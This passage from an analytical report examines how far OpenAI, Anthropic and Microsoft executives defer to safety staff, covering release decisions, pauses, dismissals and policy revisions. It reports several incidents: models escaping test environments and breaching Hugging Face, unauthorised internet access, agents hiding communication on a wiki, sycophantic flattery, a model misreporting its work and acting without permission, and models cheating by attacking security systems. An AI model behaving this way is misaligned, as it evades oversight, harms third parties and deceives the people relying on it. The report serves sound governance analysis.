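Widder (2022) had been more optimistic in a post on the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, writing that software engineers were in high demand and could "vote with our feet". The later study shows why resigning may not be enough, since the company can give the work to someone else.

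The problem continued after that study. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers that IT Brew (2026) described, over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Most said they would ignore an ethical dilemma at work.

### When engineers join safety staff

The people who build the most advanced AI models may have more power because they are much harder to replace. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that companies had to take these employees' demands seriously because they couldn't quickly train replacements. An AI technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a leading model, although the number had grown since. Some earned $5 million or more a year.

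The essay's best example is from OpenAI in 2023, when staff threatened to leave en masse after the board fired the chief executive, who then returned. Employees had enough power to defeat the board, but they used it to restore him rather than to stop a release. The essay also acknowledges that perhaps no single employee could block a risky model, since leaders control the enormous budgets. Researchers may not stay scarce either, because companies will need individual researchers less if they automate AI research.

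That prospect was the subject of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition that employees of leading AI companies published in July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The petition had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. OpenAI employees supplied 394 of them, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October.

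The petition is weak evidence that executives defer to their staff. Its signatories addressed their request to the government, not to employers, and didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, and both companies endorsed it. Their leaders may have agreed with it from the start, and they had a commercial reason to do so. According to the petition, each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If every company had to slow down together, each would lose less ground to its rivals.

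Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and some of his senior staff disagreed openly. Meta's chief scientist signed, but Zuckerberg published an argument against this kind of approach on the same day, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese technology news site. So the chief scientist's support had not changed Zuckerberg's mind, at least by then.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and urged other AI researchers to consider using "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly supported Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

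Coxon also gave a reason why such calls might fail. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quoted, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" and believed that no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Someone who believes this will hesitate to resign, because leaving could help a less careful company win. Executives who know this have less reason to fear a walkout.

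By November, employees also had doubts about particular models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

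OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also argued that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It was right about this, since Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Even if employees win a promise not to release a model, it may still be dangerous inside the company.

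Mills's sources were anonymous, and her report doesn't separate safety staff from other engineers. It is good evidence that the worry had spread well beyond a few people, but weaker evidence that employees had changed anything, because neither company said whether they had asked for the stricter requirements or the delay.

### Deferring to judgement or avoiding resignations

An executive may give way to worried engineers because he trusts their judgement or because he can't afford to lose them. The earlier model of who holds back can include the second reason. There, a decision-maker compared his share of the expected harm, *b·pH*, with his share of the cost of delay, *a·D*. If *n* engineers would each resign over a release with probability *q*, and losing each one would cost *K*, he holds back when

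*b·pH* + *nqK* > *a·D*.

Suppose a delay would cost a company $20 million, and an executive expects the company to lose $5 million from any harm the model does. He plans to release it. Ten researchers then tell him that they might resign if he does. If each has a 20 per cent chance of leaving and would cost $10 million to lose, the expected loss from resignations is 10 × 0.2 × $10 million = $20 million. The expected cost of release rises to $25 million, so he waits, even though his opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

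The executive has not deferred to the safety staff, but the researchers may have. Perhaps they threatened to leave because they trusted a reviewer's warning about failures they had never seen themselves. Her judgement would then have decided the release, because the executive needed the researchers more than he needed her. Safety staff can influence a release this way only when highly paid researchers care about the danger. Those researchers may be ready to resign over a model that could escape human control, but not over a product that fails people with speech disabilities.

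The same bargaining power can push a company to release sooner. Google lost De Freitas and Shazeer after it refused to release their chatbot. An executive who remembers such departures might approve a launch to keep his best engineers, even though his safety staff want to wait.

The clearest evidence of deference would be a costly delay that a reviewer requested without any support from engineers. Such cases are hard to find in the public record of 2026, and engineers who say nothing may still agree with the reviewer. Korbak and colleagues, who are parties to the dispute, wrote that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, some engineers who agree with a reviewer will no longer tell the executive.

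## What happened at OpenAI when safety findings and releases collided?

OpenAI released one product despite its testers' doubts and, 17 months later, cancelled another after its researchers raised concerns. It has explained both decisions in some detail but rarely names the person who made them.

### The Superalignment team

In mid-2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new Superalignment team, whose job was to prevent future AI from disempowering humanity or wiping it out. The team got about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised.

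This dispute was about computing power rather than a release date, but the trade-off was similar. Safety researchers need chips to run experiments, and OpenAI could use the same chips to train a new model or serve paying customers. OpenAI has not said who decided how many chips the team would get.

Jan Leike, who led the team together with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever had announced his departure a couple of days earlier but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

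The computing figure supports Leike's complaint, though he was a party to the dispute and his co-leader's farewell was much more positive. A company can easily break this kind of promise because outsiders can't see how it divides up its chips. The team could complain to the executives who had made the promise, or its leaders could resign. Leike's resignation made the disagreement public, but it didn't save the team.

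### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch checked for flattery.

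OpenAI chose to rely on the figures rather than the testers' impressions, and released the update on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company later admitted that going ahead had been "the wrong call", but didn't say who had made it.

Waiting would probably have done OpenAI little harm, because ChatGPT already had a working version of GPT-4o and few customers would have noticed if an update arrived a few weeks late. The downside of a delay therefore can't explain much of the decision to launch. The testers had a vague worry and no way to measure it, while the people who wanted to launch had numbers to support their case. To hold the update back, OpenAI's managers would have had to defer to the testers' judgement without being able to check it.

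OpenAI promised that in future it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was people's impressions.

### July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under research. Mark Chen argued that the move would let safety staff influence decisions earlier. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left at the time of the move, according to The Next Web. Ethics lead Chloé Bakalar and chief futurist Josh Achiam have also left. There is no public sign that safety staff had asked for the move.

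That same month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It reviewed each job before letting it resume. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

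According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team a few weeks later, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this, but neither disputes that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. They disagree largely about whether several specialists who report to the same head of safety still count as a team.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining and made it while preparing to go public.

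In defence of spreading specialists across a company, The Next Web pointed out that a central team may write warnings that nobody acts on. But then no single group sees all of a model's risks together, and outsiders find it harder to know whom to hold responsible if the company misses one.

### The August slowdown

In early August OpenAI's evaluators found that Astra, a model the company was preparing for release, was much better at hacking than earlier models. On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The next day it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

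On 18 August OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI has not said who made these decisions. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the new requirements to reporters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Research leaders may have made the decisions on the advice of their evaluators, as one would expect after the July reorganisation.

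The slowdown was expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it was watching. (This is a share of the monitored work only, so it can't be compared with the fifth of all computing power that the Superalignment team was supposed to get.)

OpenAI was also losing ground to a competitor. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. These figures come from 刘's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Anthropic did not join the pause. It said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make one necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks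 first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The effect on the next product was smaller. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Some people online wondered whether "safety" might be a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, and 刘 noted that it is hard for outsiders to tell the difference. That explanation fits the Astra decision poorly, though, because OpenAI reported that the model was more capable than expected.

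### A release with limits

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, 26 days after the "cannot rule out" statement, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

The company supported this with tests. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of these exercises, and Astra never did.

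OpenAI also limited the release. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, and more security professionals would get them later. OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

OpenAI acted like the executive in the pharmacy example who launches on time but sends questions about children to a human pharmacist. It gave up some of the product's value but kept most of it. OpenAI hasn't said whether its Safety Advisory Group, the committee of employees that advises on releases, wanted stricter limits or a longer delay, so we can't tell how far the decision departed from the group's advice.

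Customers wanted the model. By 11 September, Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. At a staff meeting around the same time, Altman discussed asking rival companies to join a voluntary pause.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

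On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited, unauthorized access to the internet during training. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had launched a few weeks earlier.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

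Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report published by Japan Today. The report called the decision a delay, but OpenAI confirmed that it would not release this version at all (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company would work on the safety of later models instead.

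This is the clearest case of a safety finding changing a release at OpenAI. The company had planned a launch but did not go ahead with it after researchers objected to the model. Most of the other cases lack evidence of what executives would have done without the warning. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained to the press why the company was following the advice against launching, whereas at Google in 2023, people familiar with the review of Bard said that the head of the review group had removed similar advice from her reviewers.

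Executives may still have been persuaded by the evidence rather than deferring to safety staff. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tests, and they could read the results for themselves. OpenAI has also not said who made the final decision, or whether anyone argued for a launch.

The cancellation made customers wait perhaps a month or two longer for an upgrade. OpenAI already had a strong Astra model on sale, and it released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The financial cost is harder to estimate, but OpenAI lacked the computing power in September to serve everyone who wanted its most expensive plan, so a new model might not have brought in many extra subscribers immediately. However, the company had to announce the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference, which must have been unwelcome.

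### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

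Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that she had been given this access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and had reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on an agreement to keep AI models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, senior leaders supported this work.

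They also denied leaking information about Astra to a news site. They addressed the letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third advisory body. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators close access, to avoid building models that are harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI defended the dismissals, saying a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers broke clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

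The public evidence isn't enough to decide between the two accounts. A company is entitled to dismiss people who break its rules on confidential information, including safety staff. But the three say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation and that they followed the rules in place at the time. Both accounts could be partly right if the rules were much less clear to the staff in August than to the investigators in October.

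The effect on their colleagues depends less on who is right. Safety staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably avoid some that OpenAI would have wanted. A written rule about contact with outside organisations would help whichever account is right.

People who resign have more control over how the public hears about their departure. David Robinson, for example, wrote an essay for The Atlantic about his resignation from OpenAI.

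### The November statement

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out different safeguards for research, employee use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

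The statement has less detail about who can block a decision. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board's safety committee oversees them, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The group does have the final say on one matter, which is whether OpenAI should make a safety incident public when employees disagree about it.

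### Why did OpenAI become more cautious?

OpenAI held back more often after July than before. Astra may have crossed a threshold that the company had written down years earlier, or the Hugging Face incident may have made going ahead riskier. Executives may also have started giving more weight to safety staff's judgement.

| Decision in 2026 | Written threshold | Earlier incident | Known role of safety staff |
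|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | None named | Hugging Face | Not public |
| Slowdown of Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Hugging Face, about a month before | Evaluators supplied the finding |
| Pause from 20 September | None named | A model's limited internet access | Staff reviewed the alert |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None named | No direct link | Researchers raised concerns |

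The threshold explains the Astra slowdown well. OpenAI announced new restrictions and extended its monitoring of Astra within a day of deciding that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. When its leaders published the first version of the framework in December 2023, no model came close to this level and the promise required nothing of them, but by August 2026 it would have been embarrassing to ignore.

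Somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems without human help. The evaluators had to decide how many was enough, and whether early results justified acting before they were sure. Their judgement had more influence because an existing rule specified what had to happen as a result.

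But the framework can't explain everything. OpenAI has said that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra's reported faults were dishonesty and a tendency to exceed its instructions, rather than a newly dangerous ability. The closest written rule is OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, but it sets no threshold for how much deception is too much.

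The Hugging Face incident explains more of the timing. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all training runs in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring of every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's reaction to escapes also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that before the attack on Hugging Face, staff had found an escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the models got out again two days later. Staff shut them down only after they had broken into another company's network. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a model had gained limited access to the internet.

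An incident can make executives more careful by teaching them that harm is more likely than they thought, and by making the company pay for more of it. The earlier model of who holds back treats these effects separately. Suppose a release could do $1 billion of harm and waiting would cost the company $20 million. Before the incident, an executive thinks the chance of harm is 1 per cent and expects the company to bear 20 per cent of the damage. Afterwards, he raises these estimates to 5 and 50 per cent.

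| What has changed | Chance of harm | Company's share | Company's expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 20% | $2 million | Release |
| Only his view of the danger | 5% | 20% | $10 million | Release |
| Only the company's exposure | 1% | 50% | $5 million | Release |
| Both | 5% | 50% | $25 million | Wait |

With these invented figures, neither effect alone would have stopped the release. Both effects were present at OpenAI. The company learned that its test environments could not contain its models, and it immediately paused some research. Outsiders were also making carelessness riskier. Just over a week before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down, according to TechSpot. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes by its AI agents.

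Some of this pressure came before the incident. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, with approval customer by customer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. But people can only pressure a company over what they know about. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company stayed quiet for weeks about another incident, in which its agents used the wiki as a message board.

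The evidence that safety staff gained standing is mixed. GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that they did. OpenAI's new monitoring rules also support that view, because they make pausing the default. If the monitoring system reports that a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the work, and they don't need to persuade an executive first.

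The episode on 20 September suggests that such a rule can be slower in practice. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. By November, OpenAI could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and work paused automatically if the monitors detected that a model had reached the internet.

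During the same months, however, OpenAI placed safety under research, spread the Preparedness team's work across several groups and dismissed three safety employees. It may have had good reasons for each decision, but they don't seem like signs that safety staff were gaining influence. The Safety Advisory Group did gain power over disclosure, but this power lets it publicise an incident rather than prevent a release.

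The incident probably best explains why OpenAI became more cautious in general, while the written threshold probably best explains what it did with Astra. Safety findings clearly had more influence after July, but it is much less clear that the people who produced them did.

The difference matters most when no test score supports a warning. GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests that OpenAI already had, whereas the people who tried GPT-4o in 2025 could say only that something felt wrong. OpenAI has promised to block a launch over such impressions, but none of the delays it explained in 2026 was based on them.

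## Does a company's culture change how much safety staff are heard?

When a company ignores its safety staff, former employees and journalists often blame its culture. That explanation is hard to test because "culture" can mean almost anything, from the values in a staff handbook to how nervous people feel in meetings. It is easier to test if it refers to habits that someone could observe:

- Whom the company promotes. If a manager delays a launch on a reviewer's advice and then misses a promotion, her colleagues will notice.
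- What happens to people who object. They may get a proper answer, a worse job or no reaction at all.
- Whether bad news travels upward. A tester's finding can lose its urgency each time another manager summarises it.
- Whether safety work survives a reorganisation. A company can keep the job titles and still lose the people who knew where the problems were.

Even with this definition, explanations based on culture can easily become circular. Suppose a journalist concludes that a company has a strong safety culture because it delayed a launch. She can't then use that culture to explain the delay. She would first need to observe the company's habits, perhaps by finding out what happened to staff who objected last year, and then see whether those habits predicted this year's decisions. AI companies rarely publish this information, so outsiders rely mostly on resignations, policy changes and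 what companies say about themselves.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. If shared values make executives listen to safety staff, Anthropic's executives should do so.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of dangerous capability. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but made protecting models from theft by hostile governments a recommendation for the industry. It also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

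Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: governments had been slow to act on AI safety, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time those studies finished.

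Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version had put "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessments. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have had to pause, possibly for years. Even someone who joined the company to make AI safer would then have a reason to hope for a reassuring test result. A strict rule that can make executives act on bad news can therefore also discourage staff from finding it.

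Critics disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the revision for GovAI, thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" on the new goals. But they ended up more positive than they began, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some of them now considered all AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

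Anthropic can reply that the promise was never absolute, because earlier versions let it relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a less careful developer was racing ahead. But that exception was in a footnote, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A researcher who took a job there because of the promise could reasonably feel misled.

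The revision is also hard to call a defeat for safety staff, because one of them led it. Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, had argued for the change for about a year. The company's leaders may have been following his advice when they dropped the promise to pause.

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and METR's first article about them already suggested an exception for reckless competitors. He didn't join Anthropic full-time until January 2025, which is evidence against the suspicion that working there shaped his views. But he still has a conflict of interest, since he works for the company and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

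### Resignations and testimony

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned about two weeks before the revision. In his public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He also described pressure to set aside what mattered most. The letter is a sign that a senior safety researcher felt this pressure at a company founded on safety. But he gave no example of a decision that had gone wrong, so outsiders can't judge whether executives had ignored good advice.

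Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, told the New York City Council on 5 October that AI companies had a start-up mindset of "Move fast, break things, fix them later", according to WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully, according to Stan's *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026). His claim about code is more useful because an auditor could check it by comparing how long engineers spent reviewing each change in 2024 and in 2026.

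Coxon, whom news reports called a whistleblower, did not accuse Anthropic of overriding its safety staff. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would have to cut corners in its oversight if the race continued. He had spent only four months there and had worked on the early training of models, not on safety. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which suggests he was sincere, though it doesn't make him better informed about how executives treated safety staff.

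The reaction inside Anthropic may be more revealing than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In late November, Mills still referred to him as the company's alignment lead, so he had apparently kept his job after saying this publicly.

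That is a good sign, but only a mild test of how Anthropic treats people who object. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also largely agreed with Coxon, so Hubinger wasn't contradicting his boss. A much harder test would be an employee publicly opposing a particular launch.

Anthropic sent Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, to the same New York hearing. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Letting the person who tests the models answer questions about them suggests some confidence in him. But attendance is weak evidence of how much a company trusts its safety staff, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come after the council warned that it could subpoena them. Meta had already accepted.

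Even a company where warnings easily reach the top may not act on them. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified that he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind founder and one of the most powerful people in the company. Turner said Google signed the deal while its senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals, according to Stan.

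### What has Anthropic held back?

Anthropic has restricted several models or activities on safety grounds. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It hadn't shown that the risk was high, but under its conservative default, uncertainty was enough to require the safeguards.

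The main safeguard was a set of filters that blocked dangerous questions and answers. Karnofsky says many people had to cooperate to make them work. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and worked with partners to make sure they ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy with other priorities and had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

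Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something like its written policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people in different departments, and everyone could see what the company had promised. Without the policy, he suggests, some staff would have made the work a priority and others wouldn't, and the filters would have been weak. Even at a company where so many people say they care about safety, staff still had other work to do, and a rule helped settle which came first.

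Anthropic said the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. Limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model may have cost it more. In April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for a time, although the limited release also let it work with large customers and attracted a great deal of attention.

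Anthropic has also slowed internal work. Besides the delayed training run it described to Mills, it paused some evaluations after security incidents in the summer of 2026 while it added monitoring, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI did the same, so the pause is weak evidence of anything special about Anthropic. In June the White House forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide, according to The Next Web, so the number of models it has withdrawn is a poor measure of its safety culture.

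No public record shows what executives wanted before safety staff gave their views on any of these decisions. Anthropic's leaders may have deferred to safety staff over Mythos Preview, or they may have wanted a limited release from the start.

### Do shared values make deference easier?

Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that shared values should help. An executive who cares about biological weapons doesn't need a business case for a filter. He also has less reason to suspect that the reviewer is exaggerating to get her way.

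Karnofsky's account gives some support to the idea that culture matters. Staff across Anthropic put a great deal of effort into safeguards whose value was uncertain, including filters that he isn't sure deserved so much. But he also thinks goodwill has limits, and argues for getting the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Even at a safety-minded company, a reviewer has to choose her requests carefully, because if a safeguard seems unreasonable to the people who have to build it, they may follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose, or turn against safety work in general.

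Shared values can also make it harder for a reviewer to stop a launch. An executive who wants to launch at an ordinary company has to weigh money against safety, but at a company with a safety mission, the executive can believe that launching is the safer choice because a delay would let a more careless rival take the lead. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for dropping its promise to pause, arguing that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

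The earlier model of who holds back can include this belief. There, waiting was worthwhile if the expected harm from release, *pH*, was greater than the cost of delay, *D*. Let *S* be the extra harm that the executive expects from rivals if his company waits. He now holds back only if

*pH* > *D* + *S*.

The release in the earlier example has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $50 million. The delay costs $20 million, so an executive who cares about all of the harm will wait. But if he thinks the delay would raise the chance of a similar accident at a rival by 4 percentage points, *S* is $40 million, waiting costs $60 million in total, and he releases the model. If he thinks the increase would be only 2 points, waiting costs $40 million and he waits.

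This executive counts the harm in full and accepts everything the reviewer's tests found. They disagree only about what a rival will do, which her tests can't measure. He may be right. But the argument always favours the launch, and *S* is so hard to estimate that he can easily choose a figure that supports what he already wanted to do.

Coxon's resignation shows that people can agree about the danger without agreeing about what to do. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon had written that reducing the danger might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. In an essay published the day before, Amodei had argued for pacing AI development but said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concluded that the agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

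That verdict is too harsh on Amodei, who had publicly called for the industry to slow down together. His position is consistent if he believes that one company's pause would simply help its rivals. But agreeing with a warning is easy, and it can make the person who gave it feel heard even when the company doesn't change its plans. Coxon was not one of Anthropic's safety staff, so the exchange can't show how Amodei treats their advice.

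Employees don't seem to think that shared values make deference to safety staff unnecessary. Some who spoke to Mills in November felt that executives at the leading AI companies had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Caring about safety doesn't give an executive the same information as the person who ran the tests, and he may be less likely to ask her if he is confident that his own judgement already takes safety into account.

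### Microsoft's two ethics groups

In early 2023, Microsoft had a central Office of Responsible AI and a separate ethics and society team that helped product designers apply the company's rules to their products.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. In a recording of the October meeting that Platformer obtained, a Microsoft vice president told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't, because the pressure hadn't changed, and added that more of the work would move into the product teams.

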